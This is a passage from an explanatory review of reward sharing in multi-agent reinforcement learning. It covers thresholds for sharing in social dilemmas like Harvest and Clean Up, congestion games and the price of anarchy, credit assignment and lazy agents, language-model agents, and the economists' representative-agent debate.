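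The two studies' results agree for Clean Up but not for Harvest. For Clean Up, Willis and colleagues' estimate corresponds to a ratio between 0.4 and 0.5, and in SocialJax the return was well below its maximum at 0.25 and reached it at 0.5. For Commons Harvest, their estimate corresponds to a ratio of at most 0.4, but in the open version of Harvest in SocialJax, a ratio of 0.5 produced only two-thirds of the best return. The studies used different maps and training procedures, so a threshold from one implementation may not apply to another, even when the game has nearly the same rules.

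Part of the disagreement also comes from the 95 per cent rule. In Harvest: Open, the return at 0.75 was 393, below the 399 the rule required. The standard deviation of the best return was 35, so a statistical test might well have accepted 0.75. When results are noisy, a significance test tends to accept too little sharing because it cannot detect the loss, while a fixed percentage can require more sharing because of a chance difference. Guo and colleagues present their figures as related to the self-interest level and leave a formal estimate to later work.

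### Checking that the game is a dilemma

Both methods assume that the agents' interests conflict. Researchers can check this with a Schelling diagram, a graph that shows what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many others cooperate. Hughes and colleagues used the same comparison for Harvest and Cleanup.

The five-player Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates how to read such a diagram. Each cooperator gives every other player 0.75 points. If none of the other four cooperates, a player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If all four cooperate, the player earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. The diagram has two parallel rising lines, with the line for defecting one point above the line for cooperating. Researchers often add a third line for the group's total, which rises from 5 with no cooperators to 15 with five.

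This graph meets all three conditions for a social dilemma. The total keeps rising as more players cooperate, a player can earn more by defecting, and each player earns 3 points when everyone cooperates but only 1 when everyone defects.

The position of the gap shows what kind of temptation the agents face. Researchers call it fear if agents gain from defecting mainly when few others cooperate, as in Stag Hunt, and greed if they gain mainly when many others cooperate, as in Chicken. Guo and colleagues found greed in Clean Up, where at least three agents have to clean before apples grow and any additional agent does better by only picking them. They found fear in all three of their versions of Harvest.

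In a learned game, researchers first need policies to label as cooperating and defecting. Guo and colleagues used policies from groups trained on the team reward as cooperators and policies from groups trained on individual rewards as defectors, and averaged the results over 30 episodes. Willis and colleagues took their cooperators from a group trained at s* and averaged over 225 episodes.

A Schelling diagram tests a game together with a particular pair of policies, so the choice of policies affects the result. Willis and colleagues found that an agent in Commons Harvest always does better by defecting, but in the Harvest games of SocialJax, an agent does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate. Willis and colleagues also found that Clean Up meets all three conditions, even though its total reward is not highest when every agent only cleans. Their cooperators both cleaned and picked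 apples, and differed from the defectors mainly by starting to clean earlier.

Externality Mushrooms shows why the check is worth making. An agent that eats a red mushroom gets 1 point. Eating a green one gives 2 points, split among all five agents (0.4 each). Eating a blue one gives 3 points to the other four agents to share, and eating an orange one destroys red mushrooms. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow.

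When Willis and colleagues lowered the retained share, the collective return fell slightly, even though these payoffs look like those of an ordinary dilemma. An agent that eats red instead of green gains 0.6 points, and the others lose 1.6 between them, so the formula above gives a threshold of 1.6/(1.6 + 4 × 0.6) = 0.4.

The Schelling diagram showed that the group's total reward was highest when one agent defected, but that agents generally earned more by cooperating. Eating a green mushroom causes more green mushrooms to grow, and the agent that ate it gets 0.4 points each time another agent eats one of those. Over a whole episode, eating green is the better choice even for a selfish agent, so there was no conflict for reward sharing to resolve.

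When Willis and colleagues trained five selfish agents together from the start, the agents ate almost only red mushrooms. They struggled to learn the benefit of green ones because it arrives many steps later and through other agents' actions. Adding agents one at a time solved this problem. An agent playing alone gets the full 2 points for a green mushroom, so it learns to prefer green before other agents join and the immediate reward shrinks.

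In SocialJax, by contrast, sharing raised the return in Mushrooms from 232 to 415. Sharing may have helped by making the reward for green mushrooms come sooner. With the Melting Pot payoffs, the immediate reward for green exceeds that for red once *k* passes 3/8, and the SocialJax return was highest at the next value tried, 0.5. If so, sharing can raise the return by making learning easier as well as by improving incentives, and the sweep over *s* cannot separate the two effects.

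A further difficulty arises in symmetric games where the best outcome requires someone to defect. Willis and colleagues constructed a three-player game, *Too Many Cooks in Prison*, in which the total reward is 7 if exactly one player defects, 6 if nobody does and 5 if two do. Selfish players have a reason to defect, so some sharing is necessary. At *s* = 3/5, each of the three best outcomes becomes an equilibrium. But the players are still interchangeable under a common share, so they need some other way to coordinate on who defects.

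### When more sharing does harm

If s* is hard to estimate, a designer might prefer to share more reward than seems necessary. In a true social dilemma this is safe for players who reason correctly, because cooperation remains dominant at every retained share from just below s* down to 1/*n*. Learning agents may still do worse, as in SocialJax's Clean Up, where the team reward produced little more than half the return of the best ratio.

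In games that are not social dilemmas, extra sharing can also lead to bad outcomes for perfectly rational players. The clearest results concern congestion games, in which players choose among resources such as roads, and each resource becomes worse to use as more players choose it.

Suppose one driver lives beside a north road and another beside a south road. Each road takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 minutes if both do. Reaching the far road adds 15 minutes. If both drivers use their near road, each trip takes 10 minutes. If each has instead ended up on the other's road, each trip takes 25 minutes.

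A selfish driver leaves this arrangement because moving to the near road cuts the trip from 25 minutes to 20, although it makes the other driver's trip 10 minutes longer. The other driver, now facing 35 minutes, moves too, and both trips then take 10 minutes. The near road is the dominant choice for selfish drivers.

A driver who gives both trips equal weight does not move. Moving would shorten that driver's trip by 5 minutes but lengthen the other driver's by 10, raising the total from 50 minutes to 55. The total would fall to 20 only if both drivers moved, which neither can bring about alone. Under reward exchange, the bad arrangement becomes stable once the drivers keep less than two-thirds of their own reward. The game falls outside Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma because the better choice does not always raise the group's total.

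Researchers measure the damage with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. It is 1 for the selfish drivers and 50/20 = 2.5 for the drivers who weigh both trips equally. The price of anarchy for a class of games is the highest value for any game in the class.

Caragiannis and colleagues worked this out in 2010 for congestion games in which costs rise linearly with the number of users. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, restate the result in a form that fits the ratio *k*. If every player counts each other player's cost *k* times as heavily as its own, the price of anarchy is

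(5 + 4k) / (2 + k)

This equals 2.5 for selfish players, 2.8 at *k* = 1/2 and 3 at *k* = 1, so worst-case outcomes get steadily worse as concern for others grows. Chen and colleagues give the explanation that the road example illustrates. A change of route affects many players, and an altruistic player takes all of them into account and so accepts more arrangements as stable.

Those additional arrangements can include good ones as well as bad ones. Chen and colleagues studied the best equilibrium as well as the worst, and their upper limit on the best equilibrium's cost, relative to the lowest possible total, falls from 2 to 1 as *k* rises from 0 to 1. Altruism thus widens the range of possible results, and a group's history or coordination determines which one it reaches.

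A worst-case figure for a whole class of games may not show how altruism affects any one game, because the worst game at one level of altruism may not be the worst at another. *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) therefore follows individual games as the weight on others' costs increases. Some games have bad equilibria only when altruism is high, even with linear costs and the same options for every player. Milchtaich also found that where a gradual increase in altruism makes an existing equilibrium worse, that equilibrium is typically unstable, so players are less likely to remain in it. This instability does not help in the road example, where the existing equilibrium stays as good as before and a new, bad one appears.

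Whether more sharing helps depends on the type of game, so a designer cannot tell from the amount of sharing alone. When each player is a negligible part of the traffic, Chen and colleagues found that altruism improves the worst case, from 4/3 for selfish players to the optimal 1 with linear costs. A single driver in a very large population cannot noticeably delay anyone by switching, so the trap in the two-driver example does not arise. When players instead split the fixed cost of the facilities they use, the worst case grows without limit as they approach full altruism.

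One remedy is to tell the players which outcome to aim for. In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, Bilò and Vinci studied players who know which choice is recommended to each player. Each player weighs its own actual cost against the extra cost it would impose if the others followed their recommendations. In the road example, the north driver would assume that the other driver belongs on the south road and see no harm in moving to the north road. Bilò and Vinci proved that if the recommendations describe the best outcome and players give the two costs equal weight, every equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost.

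## Training agents on a shared reward

A reward mixture that makes cooperation the best choice can still be hard to learn from. An agent has to work out which of its own actions increased its reward, but when rewards are shared, much of that reward depends on what other agents did. This problem, called credit assignment, helps explain why the team reward sometimes produces worse results than a smaller amount of sharing, even though it is always enough to resolve a social dilemma in theory.

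### Noise from other agents' rewards

Suppose five agents are playing Harvest, and one of them is learning whether to turn left or right at a certain spot. Turning left brings it slightly more apples on average and doesn't affect the others. Each agent's reward also varies randomly and independently, with the same variance. The agent has to try both turns many times to distinguish the benefit of turning left from this random variation.

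Sharing makes the difference smaller and adds the other agents' variation. With a retained share *s*, the difference shrinks to *s* times its original size. If each agent's own reward has variance σ², the mixture has variance

σ² × (s² + (1 − s)²/(n − 1))

The number of samples the agent needs is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference. Compared with learning from its own reward alone, it therefore needs

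1 + (1 − s)²/((n − 1)s²)

times as many samples, or 1 + (*n* − 1)*k*² in terms of the ratio *k*. For five agents the factor is about 1.1 at *s* = 0.6 and 5 at *s* = 0.2. Under the team reward it always equals the number of agents.

Learning to cooperate is different, because cooperation changes the other agents' rewards. In the five-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives up 1 point and each of the other four gains 0.75. After sharing, cooperating changes the agent's reward by 0.75 − 1.75*s* on average. This change is negative when *s* is above the threshold of 3/7, and positive but very small when *s* is just below it. Both decisions in the table have the same noise.

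| Retained share | Samples to learn the better turn (own reward alone = 1) | Samples to learn to cooperate (team reward = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | learns to defect |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | learns to defect |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

More sharing slows the learning of individual skills and speeds up learning to cooperate. An agent in Cleanup has to learn both how to pick apples efficiently and when to clean, so an intermediate amount of sharing may work best. The last column also suggests that estimates of s* from trained agents will tend to fall below the true threshold, because just under the threshold the agents may not have time to learn that cooperating earns them more reward.

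In real games, a shortage of apples can lower everyone's reward at once. The agents' rewards then vary together, and the variation no longer averages out. In the extreme case where all five rewards vary in exactly the same way, the agent learning to turn needs 25 times as many samples at *s* = 0.2. However, most learning methods subtract an estimate of the expected reward, which removes any variation the agent can predict. This helps less when the agent sees only part of the map and cannot tell what the others are about to earn. Peysakhovich and Lerer similarly expect prosocial rewards to slow learning where an agent has little influence on what others receive.

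### Lazy agents

The term "lazy agent" comes from research on teams with a single common reward. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained one central learner to control two agents and found that it often left one of them idle. Once the first agent had learned something useful, the second agent's exploration hindered the first and lowered the team reward, so the learner discouraged the second from exploring. They give the example of two footballers trained on the number of goals their team scores. The weaker player's shots usually turn out worse than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

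Later researchers, including Guo and colleagues, also use the term for an agent that stops working because others' work already earns it the shared reward. Such an agent resembles a defector, but under the team reward it gains nothing by being idle. In a group of five, picking an apple that would otherwise go to waste adds 0.2 to the agent's reward. The agent fails to learn this because it is rewarded whether it works or not, and its contribution is hard to detect among the others'. More sharing removes the reason to defect but makes this kind of laziness more likely.

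Lazy agents can be hard to identify. The full-time cleaner that emerged in Clean Up picked no apples, yet the others depended on it. Removing an agent and seeing whether the group's total falls is a better test than counting the apples it picks.

Agents that learn separately from a team reward face a related problem, which Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. An agent may receive a reward for something a teammate did out of sight and wrongly attribute it to its own last action. Sunehag and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which two independent learners failed at a game where each had only one choice to make, among three actions, because neither could distinguish its partner's exploration from randomness in the game.

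The proposed remedy, value decomposition, trains a separate value estimate for each agent. Each estimate depends only on what that agent has observed and done, and training adjusts the estimates so that their sum predicts the team reward. After training, each agent chooses the action with the highest value by its own estimate. In a range of two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than either central control or independent learning.

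Value decomposition is less reliable in social dilemmas. Guo and colleagues found that it beat training on individual rewards in several SocialJax games, including Coins and all three versions of Harvest, but did poorly in harder ones. They attribute the poor results to its simple sum, which cannot represent complicated interactions between agents.

### Training at the threshold

Another remedy is to share no more than the dilemma requires. Willis and colleagues tested this in a second set of runs on Commons Harvest and Clean Up. Their staged procedure for estimating s* did not allow a fair comparison between levels of sharing, because agents at the lower retained shares had already trained for longer. In the new runs, every group started with agents that had only trained alone, and each group kept one retained share throughout. They compared four shares: 1 (no sharing), a value slightly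 above the estimated range for s*, s* itself, and 1/7 (the team reward).

Groups without sharing did not learn to cooperate in either game. Groups in the other three conditions did, though those just above s* took longer. Groups at s* achieved the best results in both games. Willis and colleagues recommend s* over the higher value because, at the higher value, a group that happened to start out selfish might stay selfish.

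Willis and colleagues suggest that agents at s* did better than agents with the team reward because a larger stake in their own results made credit assignment easier and laziness less likely. The noise formula indicates how large this effect could be. With seven agents, the team reward multiplies the samples needed to learn an individual skill by 7, while the estimated thresholds multiply them by only 2 to 2.5. However, the runs do not isolate the cause, because Willis and colleagues did not measure how well agents assigned credit or count how many were idle. They also published the comparison only as learning curves, without final figures.

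The SocialJax results support the explanation in only some games. In Clean Up, the team reward produced little more than half the return of the best ratio. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they meet, the gap was much smaller (227 for the team reward and 260 for the best ratio). But the team reward produced the highest return in five of the nine games, including all three versions of Harvest. In those games, the benefit of stronger incentives to cooperate must have outweighed any harm to credit assignment.

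### Introducing sharing in stages

A designer can also change the reward mixture during training, so that agents learn basic skills before much of their reward depends on others. Willis and colleagues did this in their staged estimates of s*. They hoped that gradual changes would reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills when its training signal changes.

Clean Up needed extra preparation because an untrained agent has to clean for many steps before any apples appear. The researchers therefore first trained a single agent in an easier version that capped pollution at the level where apples stop growing, so that any cleaning produced some apples. They also made pollution build up more slowly when fewer agents were playing, since a lone agent could not otherwise keep up. The agents had already learned to clean and harvest when they began playing together.

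This preparation matters because sharing has no effect until some agent earns a reward. With seven agents in Clean Up, at least two have to clean at the same time to reduce the pollution. If that never happens by chance, every agent receives nothing, whatever the weights. Jin, Wei and Montana (2025), in *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, describe this as a general weakness of methods that share rewards or value estimates, because agents that rarely experience cooperation have little reason to try it. In their method, each agent instead tells the others which actions it would like them to take, and the others weigh these suggestions when they update their policies. An agent benefits when others cooperate whether or not it cooperates itself, so it can suggest cooperation before the group has ever achieved it. The method performed about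 as well as methods in which agents share values or policies, and it revealed less private information.

OpenAI had already varied the amount of sharing during training in its Dota 2 project. The goal was the full team reward, at a team spirit of τ = 1. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the researchers used lower values early on to reduce the variance of the gradient, the estimate of how to adjust the network. Under the noise formula, partial sharing requires few extra samples for a group of five. A team spirit of 0.5 is equivalent to *s* = 0.6 and multiplies the samples needed by only 1.1. The factor is 1.8 at τ = 0.8 and 5 at τ = 1. Most of the extra noise therefore comes near the end of the schedule, when the agents have already learned to move and fight.

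OpenAI Five's victory over the world champions is weak evidence for the schedule, because the researchers also repeatedly changed the game and enlarged the network from about 43 million parameters to about 158 million during almost ten months of training. Choosing a target level of sharing was also easier than in a social dilemma. All five agents had the same ultimate goal, winning the match, so full sharing was the natural end point. In a mixed-motive game, the designer could stop at s* and avoid the noisiest part of the range.

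### One learner that cares about its partner

As the earlier Stag Hunt example showed, a designer who controls only one agent can sometimes improve that agent's results by making it value its partner's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in such games, as either learner puts more weight on the other's reward, the two end up hunting together from a wider range of starting beliefs.

Suppose a player who hunts alone loses half a point, while hunting together still earns each player 2 points and foraging still earns 1. Each player starts out thinking the other is equally likely to hunt or forage. A selfish player hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 60 per cent likely to hunt, so two selfish players both forage. Each then sees the other forage and becomes even less willing to hunt.

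If one player weighs both rewards equally, its threshold falls to 30 per cent and it starts by hunting. Its partner forages at first, but becomes more confident that the other player will hunt as it sees it doing so. The partner will start hunting once its estimate rises from 50 to 60 per cent, while the prosocial player will keep hunting until its own estimate falls from 50 to 30. If the two estimates change at the same speed, the partner switches first. Both players then earn 2 points per round, and the prosocial player's gains make up for its early losses even if only its own reward is counted.

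The outcome depends on how much a player loses by hunting alone. With the earlier loss of 2 points, the partner's estimate would have to reach 75 per cent, and the prosocial player gives up before it does. In simulations, Peysakhovich and Lerer likewise found that the size of this loss affected how often pairs learned to hunt. Making one player prosocial was almost as effective as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success.

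The same approach fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the partner never has a selfish reason to cooperate. More experience only strengthens the partner's tendency to defect. A prosocial player can lead a learning partner towards cooperation only where cooperation is the partner's best reply.

Even in games that resemble Stag Hunt, one agent may have little influence. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested groups of five in which each agent played with its neighbours in a network. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt when the other four were connected only to it. One prosocial agent made little difference when all five were connected to one another.

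They also tried a joint project whose success depended on the lowest effort any member made. The group coordinated poorly even when every agent was prosocial. If all five are making the same low effort, an agent that works harder lowers its own reward without raising the minimum. The others gain nothing, so caring about them gives the agent no reason to work harder.

In more complex games, the effect also depends on what agents are likely to discover by chance. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents on a small grid. In their version of Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature one gives 2 points to both agents. One prosocial agent helped because agents moving at random often come across mature plants. Once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to do the same.

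In a grid version of Stag Hunt, having only one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chases the nearer agent, which tends to meet it alone and get hurt. After enough of these encounters, even a prosocial agent learns to stay away. When both agents were prosocial, the one not being chased had a reason to come and help.

### Language-model agents

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on individual rewards in three two-player dilemmas. Every model ended up playing greedily, even though language models start with some knowledge of human social norms and so might be expected to cooperate where small networks do not. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models at first cooperated more than greedy players would, but they stopped doing so during training.

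One of the dilemmas, Trust-and-Split, requires the agents to talk. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The group does best if the agents are honest and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins. Each agent then averages 50 points per round, since each wins half the time. If both always ask for all ten coins, they each average 27.5.

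Piche and colleagues trained agents based on Qwen-2.5-7B on either their own reward or the sum of both rewards, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the team reward. They also used Advantage Alignment, an existing method they adapted to language models. The table gives average points per round over eight training runs.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward with own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
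| Summed reward with summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward with own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the summed reward did almost as well as possible when they played together. But against a greedy agent they earned 17.5 points, less than greedy agents earn against each other. A prosocial player risks this kind of exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and training the whole group on a shared reward does not prepare its members for outsiders.

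Advantage Alignment trains each agent on its own advantage plus its partner's, with the partner's weighted by a discounted sum of the agent's past advantages. An agent that has recently done better than expected therefore learns to help its partner, and one that has done worse learns to act against it. The resulting agents cooperated fairly well with each other and lost little to greedy agents, but they also took advantage of unconditional cooperators.

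The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model family broke down under the same settings. Training also requires access to the partner's advantages, although the finished agents do not need it.

These experiments cover only the two ends of the range, *k* = 0 and *k* = 1. They leave open whether language-model agents would cooperate at a lower ratio, as agents in Clean Up did, or whether partial sharing would make them harder to exploit. There appear to be few studies of intermediate weights.

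There is more work on language models that form a team with a common goal. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem in these teams too. It lists several methods that estimate how much one agent's message influences what the others do next, so that training can reward real contributions.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the removal test to pairs of models that solve mathematical problems. One of its two methods rewards an agent for the difference between the pair's result and the result without that agent. This often improved performance, but the gains varied between models and problem sets.

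Researchers can also measure how a model responds to its share of a reward without training it. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) offered models a choice between doing a local task worth 0.35 points and paying a fee to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. Uncovering it secured a team payoff of 1 point, of which the model received a stated share. A model that maximises its own payoff should help once its share exceeds 0.35 plus the fee, so at a fee of 0.10 the threshold is a share of 0.45.

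Unlike the retained share in reward exchange, where the other agents also bear part of the cost, this share leaves the helper with the whole cost and only part of the benefit. Teams of language models may face this situation if each agent pays for its own computing time.

Three models switched close to the predicted point across nine fees, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 helped more than half the time at every share tested. Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. A threshold calculated from payoffs alone may therefore overstate how much sharing some language models need before they cooperate, at least until further training on individual rewards changes their behaviour.

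## The representative agent, and what a common weight assumes

Economists have argued over the representative agent for more than a century. McKee and colleagues drew on that argument when they observed that researchers usually gave every agent the same reward mixture, and their comparison suggests that a common weight has the same faults as the representative agent. Whether it does depends on what those faults are and on what agents with a common weight share.

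### From Marshall's firm to modern macroeconomics

*The Paradoxical Fate of the Representative Firm* (Schohl, 1999) traces the idea to 1891, when Alfred Marshall introduced the representative firm. Marshall's purpose was narrow. *Retrospectives* (Hartley, 1996) explains that he used a single typical firm to describe the supply curve of an industry whose firms differ. The curve shows how much all the firms together will sell at each price.

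Other economists disliked even this limited use. According to Hartley, they called the representative firm ephemeral and useless, and complained that it ignored important differences and could not account for growth. In *The Representative Firm*, first published in 1928, Robbins (1997) dismissed it as an afterthought and compared it to "some pale visitant from the world of the unborn". The idea then disappeared from economics for decades.

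The representative agent returned in the early 1970s, when macroeconomists began to derive models of whole economies from the choices of individuals. One motive was the Lucas critique, which Hartley discusses at length in a later book. Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data may break down once a government relies on it, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. A model built on what people want should hold up better than one built on past patterns.

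Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, gives another motive. To predict the effect of a policy, economists compare the equilibrium before it with the equilibrium after it, which makes sense only if there is one equilibrium and the economy tends to return to it. An economy with a single textbook consumer meets both conditions, but an economy with many may not. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the total demand of many rational consumers must vary smoothly with prices, respect the overall budget and depend only on relative prices, but can otherwise take almost any form. Economists could avoid this problem by assuming that the whole economy behaved like one person.

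### When a group behaves like one person

That assumption is sometimes correct. LaFrance, in *Aggregation Theory for Incomplete Systems*, credits Terence Gorman with first deriving, in 1953, the exact conditions under which a representative consumer exists. In plain words, everyone has to spend an extra pound in the same way, however much they already have. If person *i* has income wᵢ, the amount of a good that they buy at prices *p* must have the form

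aᵢ(p) + b(p)·wᵢ

The first term can differ from person to person, so tastes need not be identical, but the slope *b* in the second term must be the same for everyone. Total purchases then equal the sum of the first terms plus *b* times total income, so they do not depend on how income is distributed.

Suppose two households each spend 20p of any extra pound on food. If £100 moves from one to the other, one spends £20 less on food and the other £20 more, so total food spending stays the same. If the household that receives the money instead spends 50p of each extra pound on food, the total rises by £30 although total income has not changed. A single consumer with the combined income would spend the same amount on food before and after the transfer.

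Kirman mentions another set of assumptions, that each person's share of total income never changes and that everyone keeps spending the same proportion of their income on each good as they grow richer. He doubts that many economists would find either set plausible. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv looked for a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the population's. They found that one exists only under strong restrictions, including that each person's utility be linear in what they receive.

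Discounting illustrates the difficulty. Suppose two people each discount at a constant rate, and one values a reward one step away at 0.9 of an immediate one while the other values it at 0.5. The average is 0.7. For a reward two steps away, their values are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, but a constant discount factor of 0.7 would give 0.49. The average of their discounting therefore does not have a constant rate.

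### Kirman's objections

Kirman argued that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". Part of his case is that it has nobody to trade or coordinate with, so economists cannot use it to study unemployment, which he regarded as a failure of coordination. He also thought it failed at the tasks they did use it for.

Kirman began by pointing out that there is no formal reason to expect a group of rational people to act like one rational person. In 1986 he and Koch showed that even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income, total demand can still take nearly any form. The problem disappears only when incomes are exactly equal too, which makes the people identical.

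Even a representative that matches the group today may stop matching it after a policy change. Kirman cites a study of margin requirements, which set how much of their own money investors must put up when they buy shares. These requirements restrict only some investors. An economist could find a representative investor for the market before the rule and another for the market after it, but the two would differ, so using the first to predict how the market will react to the rule gives the wrong answer.

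His most surprising objection is that a representative can prefer an outcome that everyone it represents rejects. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984. In a simpler one, Ann and Ben have equal incomes and buy grain and cloth, with cloth always costing 1 per metre. Ben buys the 10 metres of cloth he needs and spends the rest of his income on grain. Ann values each of her first 40 sacks of grain at 1.1 metres of cloth and each further sack at 0.3 metres.

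| Situation | Price of grain | Income each | Ann buys | Ben buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50 | 50 cloth | 20 grain, 10 cloth | 20 grain, 60 cloth |
| B | 1 | 40 | 40 grain | 30 grain, 10 cloth | 70 grain, 10 cloth |
| C | 0.25 | 14 | 56 grain | 16 grain, 10 cloth | 72 grain, 10 cloth |

The representative agent is one person who makes the total purchases. In situation B, this person has an income of 80 and could have bought the total from A for exactly 80, but chose something else, so they prefer B to A. They also prefer C to B, because in C they get two more sacks of grain and the same amount of cloth. The representative therefore prefers C to A.

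Ann and Ben both prefer A to C. In C, Ann has grain worth 48.8 metres of cloth to her, compared with the 50 metres she had in A, and Ben has 16 sacks instead of 20. The move from A to B helped Ben and hurt Ann, and the move from B to C did the reverse, but each lost more overall than they gained. The totals do not show who gained and who lost at each step, so an economist who used the representative to judge policy would recommend C.

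Kirman's last objection is that when data contradict a model with a representative agent, the assumption of a single agent may be wrong rather than the theory of behaviour. For example, Americans' consumption varies less than a theory of long-term planning predicts for one consumer. Some economists responded by giving the consumer more elaborate expectations, but Kirman points to a model by Richard Clarida that produces smooth consumption just by including people of different ages.

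An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy of varied households, each with ordinary preferences, and then tried to explain its total employment, consumption and wages as the choices of one household. That household needed preferences that shifted over time or that broke the usual rule that people value each extra unit less as they have more. Economists often get the same odd result from American data.

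### The case for averages

The main defence of the representative agent is practical. Kirman quotes Arthur Lewbel, who called its usual use illegitimate but expected it to survive because it simplifies so much work. Kirman compares this reasoning to looking for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there.

*Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (Krusell and Smith, 1998) offers a stronger defence of the representative agent. In its model, people save because they cannot insure themselves against losing their jobs, and luck with employment leaves some much richer than others. Forecasting the economy exactly would require tracking everyone's wealth, but Krusell and Smith found that average wealth alone gave almost perfect forecasts.

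The result holds because the economy comes close to meeting Gorman's condition. Most people with savings put aside about the same fraction of an extra pound. The poorest save a different fraction, but they own so little that they barely affect the total. An economy would not come close to meeting the condition if people with similar jobs and wealth had very different prospects. Economists have since built models in which the average predicts less well. Even where the average predicts well, it cannot show how a policy affects the rich and the poor separately.

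Averages can therefore be good enough for some purposes, but an economist has to check whether they are. Diversity can even make a group more predictable. Suppose each shopper stops buying a product once it reaches a certain price. If that price is the same for everyone, total demand collapses there, but if it varies between shoppers, demand falls gradually. Kirman argued for this reason that economists should put more diversity into their models, even if they want total demand to behave well.

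### Four ways for agents to be alike

McKee and colleagues call a population homogeneous when its agents have identical or very similar policies, for instance because they trained in the same conditions or have the same motivations. This definition combines several properties that a designer can set separately.

| What the agents have in common | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| The same weight | Their policies and, except under the team reward, their objectives |
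| The same network parameters | Their actions, since each observes something different |
| The same training partners | Their weights and policies |
| One objective for the whole group | Their policies and roles |

Agents share parameters when one neural network controls all of them. Parameter sharing is a common way to save computing time, and it works with any weight. It limits differences in behaviour more than a common weight does, because two agents with the same observations will choose each action with the same probability. They can still act differently if one is near the river and the other is in the orchard. Parameter sharing is the closest match to some models that Kirman describes, in which an economist works out one firm's strategy and assumes that all its competitors have chosen the same one. Willis and colleagues gave their agents separate networks.

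Whether agents share a common weight is separate from whether their training partners change. McKee and colleagues point out that most earlier agents in mixed-motive games had trained against copies of themselves or in a fixed group, so each met only a narrow range of behaviour. In their experiments, they trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. They did this for both uniform and mixed populations, so agents with a common weight still played with changing partners. Conversely, agents with different weights could train in a fixed group.

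Agents with the same weight usually have different objectives, because each one's "own reward" is a different quantity. Suppose one agent picks an apple that another would otherwise have picked. The group's total stays the same, but the reward of the agent that got the apple is higher by

s − (1 − s)/(n − 1) = (ns − 1)/(n − 1)

With five agents and *s* = 0.6, the difference is half a point, and the other agent loses the same amount. The expression is zero only at *s* = 1/*n*, which is the team reward. No agent then cares who picks the apple, so the group has a single objective. Each agent would rather pick the apple itself if the share is larger, and would rather another agent picked it if the share is smaller. Agents with a common weight above 1/*n* are therefore equally concerned about one another but still compete.

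### Does a common weight make policies alike?

According to McKee and colleagues, a common weight "implies a homogeneous population of policies". If this means that the agents will learn to behave alike, experiments contradict it.

The clearest counterexample comes from Clean Up, where Willis and colleagues recorded an agent that cleaned full-time and never picked an apple, although all seven agents had the same retained share. The agents also had the same abilities and began each episode at random locations, so neither a special skill nor a favourable starting position explains the division of work.

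This recording comes from one of five runs, so it shows that specialisation can happen under a common weight but not how often it does. Willis and colleagues do not report the retained share at which they made it. Their schedule ended with the team reward, so by the end the group may have had a single objective as well as a common weight.

The cleaner's reward depends on *s*. Suppose the other six agents pick 100 apples each. Under the team reward, all seven agents receive about 86 points, so the cleaner does as well as the pickers. At *s* = 0.29, near the estimated threshold for this game, each picker receives 88 points and the cleaner 71. The agents may all want somebody to clean, but each would prefer that another agent do it. A representative-agent model leaves out this conflict because it treats the group as a single agent.

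An average of the agents' policies would not describe such a group either. In a two-agent game where one must clean while the other picks, both jobs always get done if the agents divide the work. The average of their policies is to clean half the time and pick the other half. If both agents follow that average independently, they make the same choice half the time, and one job goes undone.

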